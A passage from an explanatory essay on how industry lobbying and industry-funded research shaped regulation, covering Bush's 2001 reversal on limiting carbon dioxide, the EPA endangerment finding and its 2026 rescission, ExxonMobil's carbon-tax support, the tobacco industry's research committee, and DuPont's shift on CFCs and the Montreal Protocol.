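Coal and utility companies took little notice of the promise during the campaign because they expected a Republican president to go easy on them. That changed in February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U-Turn on Emissions Shows Big Energy Clout*, a top energy executive telephoned one of Bush's closest aides and asked that the president's first address to Congress leave out a line repeating the promise. Bush gave the address on 27 February without the line. But Whitman had repeated the promise in public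 that day and the day before, and industry lobbyists began calling everyone they knew in the administration.

Executives from coal, utility and railroad companies also came to Washington in late February, two weeks before Bush withdrew the proposed carbon limit, to warn that it would "kill coal". The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on a *Washington Post* report, says they asked instead for government subsidies for experimental "clean coal" technology. They included executives from companies that the limit would have bound.

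On 1 March Haley Barbour, a former Republican Party chairman who lobbied for the coal-burning utility Southern Company, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a memo asking whether "environmental policy still prevails over energy policy". He sent copies to several other senior officials but not to Whitman or Paul O'Neill, the treasury secretary, who had warned publicly about global warming. On 6 March four Republican senators wrote to Bush asking him to clarify his position.

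Representative Joe Barton, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for any carbon law, told Cheney and other officials that he would not let one through. He and aides to the House leadership repeated this at a meeting on Friday 9 March. White House staff sent Bush a recommendation the same day and drafted his letter over the weekend. Bush told Whitman his decision on Tuesday morning, shortly before he announced it.

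Bush denied that he had given in to industry. "I was responding to reality," he said, referring to the energy shortage. Jack Gerard, the head of the National Mining Association, said the lobbying was spontaneous because there had been no time to organise a campaign. That may be true, but lobbying can influence a decision without being coordinated.

Several people claimed privately that outside pressure had influenced the decision. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank with some corporate funding that disputed the case for climate policy, told his allies the next day that they had won "a famous victory". In a resignation letter of 16 March, published by the Department of Energy (2023), the energy consultant Jane Hughes Turnbull told the energy secretary that pressure from the National Coal Council, an advisory body, had contributed to the decision. But Ebell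 had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and a resignation letter is weaker evidence than a record of the meetings would be. The deleted line is better evidence, because a specific request came before a specific change.

The best argument for Bush's account is that he could not have kept the promise anyway. On 15 March, senators and representatives of both parties introduced bills to limit all four pollutants, according to the environmental group NRDC (2001). A Senate committee approved one of the bills by a single vote in 2002, but the full Senate never took it up. Barton's warning was probably accurate. Still, Bush could have asked Congress to pass the limit even if he expected it to refuse, but he announced that he opposed the limit instead.

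The documents on ExxonMobil's influence mostly concern a different decision, Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol that same month. The treaty required rich countries to cut emissions. Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting* quotes notes that advised an official to tell the coalition, an industry group opposed to Kyoto, that the president had rejected the treaty "in part, based on input from you". CorpWatch's *US* reports that ExxonMobil had publicly denied any involvement. The notes are damaging, but they don't prove how Bush reached his decision, because diplomats write talking points to please their guests. The Washington Post's *Energy Task Force Meetings Participants* shows an Exxon representative meeting Cheney's energy staff on 14 February, but the same list of about 300 groups and individuals includes the conservation group Defenders of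 Wildlife, so a meeting alone doesn't prove influence.

### The three texts compared

President Bush withdrew the promise to limit carbon dioxide in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators* (2001). On 11 June, in *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (Bush, 2001), he announced the research and technology programmes that replaced it.

| | Speech, September 2000 | Letter, March 2001 | Remarks, June 2001 |
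|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from power plants | Required cuts | No required cuts | No required cuts; advisers to consider other approaches |
| Who is bound? | All power plants | Power plants, but only for the other three pollutants | Nobody |
| Deadline for carbon dioxide | A "reasonable period", which Bush left undefined | None | None |
| Next step | Work with Congress, industry and environmental groups | Keep examining science, technology and markets | Start a research initiative and a technology initiative |

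In the letter, Bush gave legal, economic, scientific and technical reasons for changing his mind. The legal reason was that carbon dioxide "is not a 'pollutant' under the Clean Air Act", the main federal law on air pollution. Even if that had been right, it was no reason to abandon a promise to seek a new law.

The economic reason was more substantial. A study by the Department of Energy's statistical agency had found that carbon limits would push utilities from coal to gas and raise electricity prices significantly, and California was already short of power. Bush called the study "important new information", and it was fair to call it new because it appeared in December 2000, after his promise.

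However, the study tested a much harsher policy than the one Bush had promised. Adele Morris, an economist at the Treasury, pointed this out two days before the letter in a memo titled *Global climate change and a possible multi-emissions strategy* (Morris, 2001). She explained that the study had modelled a return to 1990 emissions by 2005 or 2008, followed by a further 7 per cent cut. According to the study itself, milder limits would raise prices much less. Bush's promise named no target and specified only a reasonable period, so he could have chosen a slower schedule.

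The study had also left out some ways to cut costs, such as buying emission permits from other countries. David McIntosh, a Republican congressman who opposed climate regulation, had commissioned it. His subcommittee's staff director had worked for CEI and later returned there. Ebell thanked both men for a study that "gave the administration the cover they needed". An unnamed former official told the Center for Public Integrity that the study's terms had made it "very rigged". That goes further than necessary, since the agency disclosed the omissions on the second page and the fault lay mainly in using the results to judge a different policy.

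Bush's third reason was the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Morris thought the science was becoming more conclusive and advised against ruling out eventual mandatory cuts. But she did not support a limit on power plants alone, because they produced only about 30 per cent of the country's greenhouse gases. She preferred to price carbon where companies extract or import fuel, which would affect the whole economy. Her objection is a respectable argument against the original promise, but Bush did not make it in the letter, and he proposed no broader limit in June.

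### What the new programmes paid for

Bush said in June that the United States had spent $18 billion on climate research since 1990, three times as much as any other country. He proposed spending more through a Climate Change Research Initiative, whose priorities the commerce secretary would set. A National Climate Change Technology Initiative would pay for demonstration projects and work on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground.

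The first grants followed within weeks. The White House's *Action on Climate Change Review Initiatives* (2001) lists more than $120 million over three years for NASA to study subjects such as clouds, the carbon cycle and aerosols (fine particles that can warm or cool the air). The Department of Energy committed $25 million to carbon storage. In one project with nine energy companies, including BP, Shell and Chevron, the government paid $5 million of a total cost of more than $25 million.

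Steven Nadel, who headed the energy efficiency group ACEEE, complained that Bush's only proposals were "to expand a couple of research initiatives". Ebell of CEI praised the president for requiring scientific understanding before action. The two men described the policy in much the same way but disagreed about whether it was good.

On 14 February 2002 Bush added a voluntary target to cut the country's greenhouse gas intensity, the emissions for each dollar of economic output, by 18 per cent in ten years. Total emissions can still rise under such a target if output grows fast enough. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change, quoted in a companion article by the Center for Public Integrity (2003), expected emissions to rise about 12 per cent even if the country met the target, which implies that output would grow by about 37 per cent (1.37 × 0.82 ≈ 1.12). The government expected intensity to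 fall 14 per cent without any new policy. With the same growth in output, emissions would then have risen about 18 per cent, so meeting the target would have left emissions in 2012 roughly 5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

The Edison Electric Institute, the main lobby for electric utilities, called the target "ambitious but achievable". Its head, Thomas Kuhn, had reportedly telephoned White House aides the year before to argue against the carbon promise. Entergy, Cinergy and American Electric Power were less pleased. They had wanted carbon limits soon because they thought limits were inevitable, and they felt shut out of the White House discussions. Morris had suggested that utilities might also support limits because they could receive valuable emission permits free and end up better off than without a limit.

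Congress never passed Bush's remaining proposal, to limit the other three pollutants, which failed on a tied committee vote in 2005. But the government's 2005 budget included $5.2 billion for climate science, energy technology, voluntary programmes and related foreign aid, according to *The U.S. Climate Change Vision*, by Bush's science adviser, Marburger.

It is hard to say how much carbon dioxide the promised limit would have prevented. Coal generated more than half of American electricity in 2001 and less than a fifth by 2023, largely because gas became cheap. The shift from coal to gas that Bush had warned about happened without a federal carbon limit, and power plant emissions fell with it. A limit would probably have started the shift sooner, when utilities were still planning new coal plants.

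### Research on the problem and research on the remedy

Bush's two initiatives had different implications for regulation. If the government must understand what causes warming before it limits emissions, each unanswered question about clouds or aerosols can justify more delay. Research on carbon capture, by contrast, starts from the assumption that emissions are a problem, and success would make a later limit cheaper to meet.

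In April 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, drafted a communications plan on climate science. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the plan proposed a $2 million campaign to recruit five "independent scientists" who would argue in the media that science did not support the Kyoto treaty. The drafters would count it as a victory if ordinary citizens came to see climate science as uncertain. Because they had settled on the message before recruiting the scientists, the plan was for publicity about research rather than a request for more of it.

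The plan became public before anyone carried it out in that form, so it is good evidence of what its drafters wanted but not of what they achieved. Two of the people named in it, Ebell and Exxon's Randy Randol, were active again in 2001. On 6 February, Randol faxed the White House ExxonMobil's *Global Climate Science-Issues for 2001* (2001), which discussed the international panel that assesses climate science and recommended changes to the team representing the United States.

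In November 2002, ExxonMobil pledged up to $100 million over ten years to Stanford University's Global Climate and Energy Project. Other companies were expected to bring the total to $225 million. The scientists would work on low-emission technologies, including solar cells, biofuels, hydrogen and carbon storage. They could publish their results, but a committee of the sponsors' representatives oversaw the research plan. Developing these technologies does not cast doubt on global warming, so the project differed from the tobacco industry's research council, which had paid for studies that drew attention away from cigarettes.

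The company could support this research and oppose regulation at the same time. In 2001 the State Department called it one of those "most actively and prominently opposed to binding approaches", according to Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Follow-Up Exxon Meeting*. In 2002 the company gave $25,000 towards CEI's annual dinner. The Stanford pledge was 4,000 times as large, but the size of a gift is a poor measure of its political effect, because lobbying costs much less than developing an energy technology.

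Research on technology can also become a reason for delay. In March 2001, when Bush dropped his promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, one reason he gave was that nobody sold equipment to remove and store it. In 2024, under President Biden, the EPA adopted standards based on carbon capture for some coal and gas plants. On 14 September 2026, under President Trump, it repealed most of them, saying the technology was not available at the necessary scale and pace (EPA, 2026). The Edison Electric Institute supported the repeal of the capture-based standards (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*).

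The objection may be correct. Capture remains expensive, and engineers have built few large projects at power plants. But a utility that captures its carbon dioxide can seldom sell it for enough to cover the cost of the equipment and energy. Unless a law, a tax or a subsidy changes that, the technology will have few customers however much research the government funds. No federal rule has yet forced an existing power plant to cut its carbon dioxide emissions, so American companies have had little reason to bring the cost down by building capture equipment in quantity.

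### How the research supported regulation

In 1999 a coalition that included environmental groups and a solar trade association asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for a vehicle pollutant if its administrator judges that the emissions contribute to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. A scientific judgement therefore creates a duty to regulate, which it did not do under the 1990 research act.

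The EPA refused the petition in a September 2003 notice (EPA 2003). It argued that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases and that doing so would be unwise even if it had. It also argued that the president's voluntary programmes and research, which had replaced the promised limit on carbon dioxide, were already addressing the problem.

Massachusetts and other states sued, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the EPA. It held that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the act, contradicting Bush's letter. The agency could refuse to regulate only for reasons connected to whether the gases were dangerous, so it could not refuse because it preferred voluntary programmes. Uncertainty would excuse it only if it was too great for the agency to form a reasoned judgement.

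A government that pays for independent research cannot be sure that the results will support its policy. To show that warming was already doing harm, the majority cited a 2001 National Academy report that Bush's own advisers had requested. The judges relied on the report's account of what scientists knew, whereas Bush had used it in his June remarks mainly to list the unknowns.

The EPA under President Obama issued its *endangerment finding* in December 2009, concluding that six greenhouse gases threatened public health and welfare. The agency relied heavily on assessments by the international climate panel, the National Academy and the federal programme that Congress had created in 1990. Limits on emissions from new cars followed in 2010. *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, calls the finding the direct result of the Supreme Court's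 decision.

The research programme therefore contributed to binding rules, though nearly two decades after it began. Those rules also depended on the Clean Air Act, which already required the EPA to act on evidence of danger, and on states being able to sue when the agency did not.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In August 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the finding. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, one of the agency's arguments was that the causes and effects of climate change were too uncertain. For this argument, the agency relied on a report that the Department of Energy had commissioned from five scientists, whom *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes as known for contrarian views. Two environmental groups challenged how the department had set up the panel. In January 2026 a federal court declared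 that the department had violated a law requiring open meetings, public records and a fair balance of views.

By then the argument about uncertainty was becoming a liability. In its final rule, published on 18 February 2026, the EPA instead justified the rescission by arguing that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to matter, and that regulating them would be costly and futile. The rule took effect on 20 April (Davis Polk, 2026). It rescinded only the finding for vehicles (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, 2026), but it also removed every federal greenhouse gas standard for them. In September the agency proposed removing the remaining standards for power plants too.

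Twenty-four states and many campaign groups have sued. In April, the environmental groups asked the court to wait 90 days before calling for briefing proposals, so that the EPA could reconsider, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. By mid-August the court had no schedule for hearing the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. No court had ruled on whether the rescission was lawful by early December 2026. If judges accept that the act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, a future president could not restore the rules without Congress.

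Without a regulator, oil companies may be exposed to lawsuits. The city of Boulder, Colorado, is suing fossil fuel companies for billions of dollars in climate damages. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, explained that the companies and the Justice Department want the Supreme Court to stop the case because, they argue, the EPA regulates these emissions, not state courts. That argument is awkward for the administration, which says the EPA has no such power. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Chemnick that the government could still argue that the Constitution reserves the matter for federal authorities, but that the argument was now weaker.

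The national climate assessments are also in doubt. The government published the fifth in November 2023, and under the 1990 act the sixth is due by November 2027. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteer authors working on the sixth, and that summer it took down the website that held the earlier assessments.

George W. Bush's administration also missed its deadline. Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge ordered the administration to produce the overdue assessment, which it did the following May. A court can enforce a deadline like this, but it can't as easily make officials recruit good authors.

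### Whether more science settles the argument

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research often prolongs political disputes. He wrote that nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce different bodies of sound evidence. A plant geneticist and an ecologist may both do good work on a genetically modified crop and reach conclusions that favour opposite policies. Each side can then choose the facts that fit its values, and politicians can call for more research to avoid saying which values they prefer. Further study may also increase uncertainty by revealing new complications. Sarewitz therefore wanted people to argue openly about values before using science to pursue and monitor their chosen goals.

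Much of the 2001 episode supports him. After $18 billion of research, Bush still said that nobody could determine "what constitutes a dangerous level of warming". More measurements would not have fully answered that question, because people have to decide how much loss is acceptable, who may bear it and how much they would pay to avoid it. The lobbying before Bush's letter was mainly about coal, electricity prices and the president's supporters, so better climate models would probably not have changed Barbour's memo.

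The court case is harder to reconcile with the strong version of Sarewitz's argument. By 2007 research had settled enough for the Supreme Court to hold a reluctant government to its duty. The evidence had made the science difficult to dispute in court, and by 2026 the EPA preferred to defend its repeal without doing so. But the dispute continued, as Sarewitz would have expected, with the administration making new arguments about cost and the limits of federal power.

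The two parts of the record are compatible. In the Clean Air Act, Congress had already decided that the government should control air pollution that endangers people. Sarewitz wanted politicians to make that value judgement first, and once they had, science could help to decide a case. In 2001, by contrast, Bush withdrew the goal and offered research without saying what findings would restore it.

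### Industry support for a carbon price

ExxonMobil began to support a carbon tax in January 2009, when Congress was preparing to consider a cap on emissions with tradable permits instead. A tax set by law would bind every company that sold fossil fuel, so ExxonMobil was asking for more than research. But critics noticed that it had endorsed the option with less support in Congress. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill that June, but the Senate never voted on it.

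The company later backed the Climate Leadership Council, a group founded by senior Republicans, and in 2018 pledged $1 million to a campaign for its plan. The council had proposed in 2017 to tax carbon dioxide at $40 a ton and return the money to the public. In exchange, the government would phase out much of the EPA's authority over carbon dioxide and end lawsuits against emitters, although the council later dropped the condition about lawsuits. A high enough tax might well cut emissions more cheaply than detailed regulation, as Morris had argued in 2001. But the deal would have been bad for the public if a later Congress had cut the tax without restoring the EPA's authority.

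The tax would also have helped companies that sell gas. A coal plant emits about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity and an efficient gas plant about 0.4 tons, so a tax of $40 a ton would add roughly $40 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and $16 to that of gas power. ExxonMobil had become one of the country's largest gas producers in 2010, and its interest in the policy resembled Enron's a decade earlier.

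In June 2021 the British broadcaster Channel 4 News showed a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. Reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, had posed as recruiters and interviewed him by video. McCoy said that a carbon tax would not happen, and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. He also said that the company had fought some of the science, and that this was not illegal.

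Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, condemned the remarks. He said they did not represent the company's position and that its commitment to carbon pricing was firm. McCoy apologised. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August.

The recording shows an insider who expected his company's proposal to fail and saw an advantage in making it anyway. Such evidence is missing for Sam Altman's 2023 request for an AI licensing agency. The recording is still limited evidence, because McCoy thought he was impressing a potential employer and did not set the company's policy. Other executives may have sincerely supported the tax while sharing his doubts about Congress.

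A better test of companies' support for a carbon price is what they do when one has a real chance of passing. BP also supported carbon pricing in principle, but in 2018 it spent about $13 million to defeat a carbon fee on the ballot in Washington State. It objected that the fee exempted some large polluters and would not return the money to the public. Those were specific criticisms, and a company can support a policy without accepting every version of it. But voters rejected the measure, and BP had helped to defeat the carbon price that was actually on offer.

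## Tobacco and ozone: industry research that delayed rules and industry research that came before them

American cigarette makers and DuPont both responded to early warnings about their products by paying for research and promising to act if it found harm. Congress gave a federal agency authority over cigarettes 55 years after the cigarette makers' pledge. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs four years after scientists warned about them, and an international treaty followed nine years later. Neither industry had begun by asking for regulation, so these cases don't show a call for regulation becoming a call for research, but they help test whether industry research necessarily delays rules.

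### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. Reports of experiments on mice had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the sponsors replied that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". In the text reproduced in *TIRC Announced*, they pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, would spend the money with advice from scientists who had no interest in the cigarette industry.

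The sponsors did not say in the advertisement what they would do if the research found their products harmful. But George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another Philip Morris vice-president repeated the promise in 1972.

Some of the doubt in 1954 may have been honest. An industry lawyer recalled that many tobacco officials expected researchers to disprove the cancer claims. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute found that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to *Two Surgeon General's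 reports on smoking and cancer*. The doubts the companies expressed publicly after that are much harder to defend as sincere.

### Who chose the tobacco research

The companies selected the committee's scientific advisers, and nobody known to favour the cancer hypothesis sat on the original board. In 1959 its chairman, Clarence Cook Little, listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. He testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the council's grantees said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

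Lawyers chose some projects without consulting the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) drew on leaked documents showing that the companies' top lawyers gave "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations in the 1970s and 1980s. After the council rejected Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University in 1981, the lawyers funded his research on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. Rothschild, who also testified for the industry in Congress, said there was no quid pro quo. Bero explains in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that using lawyers also helped the companies keep research from people suing them.

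The council had given more than $223 million in grants by 1993, the Los Angeles Times reported, and TobaccoTactics puts the industry's disclosed total at over $300 million in about 40 years. This money paid for real laboratory work, unlike the petroleum industry's 1998 plan for publicity about climate science, and some of that work alarmed the sponsors. In 1977 Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council had funded attempts to produce tumours in mice with condensed smoke.

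Most of the scientists the council funded believed that smoking caused serious disease, but in four decades the council never acknowledged that anyone had proved it. The companies could therefore pay for competent research and ignore what the researchers thought. Lorillard's research director admitted in a 1974 memo that the industry had selected its joint programmes "for various purposes, such as public relations, political relations, position for litigation".

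### The court's ruling and the length of the delay

On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, treated the research council as part of the joint enterprise behind the scheme and placed its special projects under the heading of research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers". She found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged. She also found that scientists had not reached a consensus on smoking before the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

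Kessler held the companies liable under a racketeering law best known for its use against organised crime (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*). An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009 (Myers, 2009, *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms 2006 Lower Court Ruling*). The companies had already dissolved the council under a 1998 settlement with the states, and Kessler barred them from re-creating it (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*).

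The penalties were light. Kessler complained that an earlier appeals ruling had prevented her from imposing heavier ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The companies had to publish corrections, but the notices did not reach shops until 2023, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*.

Congress passed the first federal law requiring a warning on cigarette packs in July 1965, eleven and a half years after the Frank Statement. The same law barred states from requiring different health warnings on packs. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress granted that power in June 2009.

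The research council does not explain all 55 years of delay. Tobacco states also had powerful legislators, and tens of millions of voters smoked. In January 1954, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, so the council did not keep the suspicion from the public. But it helped the companies argue in court and in Congress that the question was still open, long after independent scientists had answered it.

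### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The process has four steps:

1. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. The British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.
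2. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>. The chlorine is then free to attack more ozone.

Because the chlorine survives, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1974 nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, so the warning was based on laboratory chemistry and calculation.

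### DuPont's pledge and the aerosol ban

DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States and a quarter of the world's supply. In 1972, before Molina and Rowland published, it helped set up a panel through which manufacturers pooled money for atmospheric research, according to Smith (1998). The panel paid for peer-reviewed studies, and DuPont itself spent an average of $1 million a year on atmospheric science for a decade.

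DuPont told Congress in 1974 that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). It also promised to stop making any CFC that credible data showed to be a threat to health. It repeated the promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, this time referring to "reputable evidence". About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study.

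According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont meanwhile urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the science. It tied the postponement to the arrival of reputable evidence, but this condition was weak because DuPont did not define such evidence and would judge for itself whether it had arrived.

In 1975 a federal task force recommended restricting CFCs if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed its assessment of the danger. The academy broadly confirmed it in 1976, and the government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Consumers had already begun to abandon them, and Johnson Wax, a consumer products company, had announced in 1975 that it would stop using them. According to Smith, the ban halved American CFC consumption and eliminated a third of DuPont's CFC business.

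### Resistance, then a reversal

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the rules to other uses. DuPont helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. Independent reports by the National Academy in 1982 and 1983 then strengthened the group's case by lowering the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration also had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped developing substitutes, on which it had been spending $3 million to $4 million a year.

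In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted a loss this large or this fast, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine was the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence, including figures showing that CFC production was growing again. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested.

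In a statement that September, DuPont said it had opposed further rules while the science was uncertain because it expected scientists to answer the main questions fairly quickly. It now thought the answers could take decades, so it concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before measurements from aircraft had firmly linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but opposed a complete phase-out. In February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

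Less than three weeks later, an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3 per cent since 1969 over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, though when they visited senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

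DuPont honoured its pledge late and slowly. It was still making CFCs in 1995, though it had cut production for sale by 75 per cent since 1986 and said the US government had asked it to continue. Existing refrigerators and air conditioners needed CFCs, so stopping immediately would have been disruptive. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) notes that the phase-out eventually helped the ozone layer to recover.

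### The pledges and the treaty compared

| Question | Tobacco's research committee, 1954 | DuPont's pledge, 1975 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody | DuPont, by a promise that nobody could enforce | Countries that ratify it |
| Who decides? | The companies | DuPont | Governments |
| Can they stop anyone? | No | DuPont could stop only its own production | Yes, through national laws |
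| What is the trigger? | None | "Reputable evidence", which DuPont left undefined | Fixed dates, with regular scientific reviews |
| Who controls the research money? | The companies and, for special projects, their lawyers | The manufacturers' panel, for the studies it funds | Mostly governments |

Weissman and DuPont both promised to stop selling a harmful product, so such a promise does not separate the two industries. DuPont's was more useful because it named a specific harm, and senators could quote it back to the company 13 years later. But in early March 1988 DuPont could still answer that the evidence was not good enough. The government's 1975 condition for acting worked better because the National Academy judged the evidence and federal agencies had the power to act on it.

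Independent control of the science mattered in a similar way. Tobacco companies could not stop outside scientists from showing that cigarettes caused cancer, but they could keep funding research that supported their side. The CFC makers funded only part of the ozone research, and DuPont let one of its scientists join an international panel whose conclusions the company would find hard to reject.

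Scientists had counted the lung cancer deaths of smokers by the 1950s, but cigarettes did not get a regulator until decades later, so measurable harm was clearly not enough to bring about regulation. The aerosol ban came seven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole, though the hole was frightening and simple to picture, and it did help to produce the treaty. These dates suggest that ozone rules came sooner for some reason other than the harm being easier to measure.

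### Did DuPont move for profit?

Critics of DuPont argue that it accepted regulation once it could make money from CFC substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe largely agree. CFCs had become a cheap commodity made by too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to produce them. Customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

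Smith's figures support this account. In the early 1980s the CFC business earned about 3 per cent of its sales after tax, which would have been only $18 million on annual sales of $600 million. DuPont did not raise its research spending on substitutes to the company's normal share of sales until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. DuPont's CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, so it did not change sides because they were expiring, contrary to a popular version of the argument.

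DuPont gave a different explanation. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Even if true, this proves little, because the company had already committed to substitutes in 1986.

Profit does not explain the timing, however. CFCs had earned poor returns since the 1970s, and DuPont had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, but it spent the next few years fighting regulation. By 1986 the Antarctic hole had made the danger more urgent, CFC production was growing again, and Steed expected strict American rules unless industry acted first. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act gave the EPA a legal basis for such rules by requiring action against substances likely to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals, and DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban that American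 rules alone could reduce its sales while those rivals carried on.

European producers also stood to gain from selling substitutes, but they accepted limits reluctantly and wanted room for production to grow. Their governments had rejected the American approach to aerosols, so the producers had less to fear from rules at home. This comparison suggests that DuPont acted because it expected regulation, and that the prospect of profit made regulation much easier to accept.

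Cigarette companies had neither incentive, because until 2009 no federal agency could restrict cigarettes as the EPA could restrict CFCs, and the companies had no safe cigarette to sell instead. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large company because they made up about 2 per cent of its sales, whereas Philip Morris would have had almost nothing left to sell if it had kept Weissman's promise in 1954.
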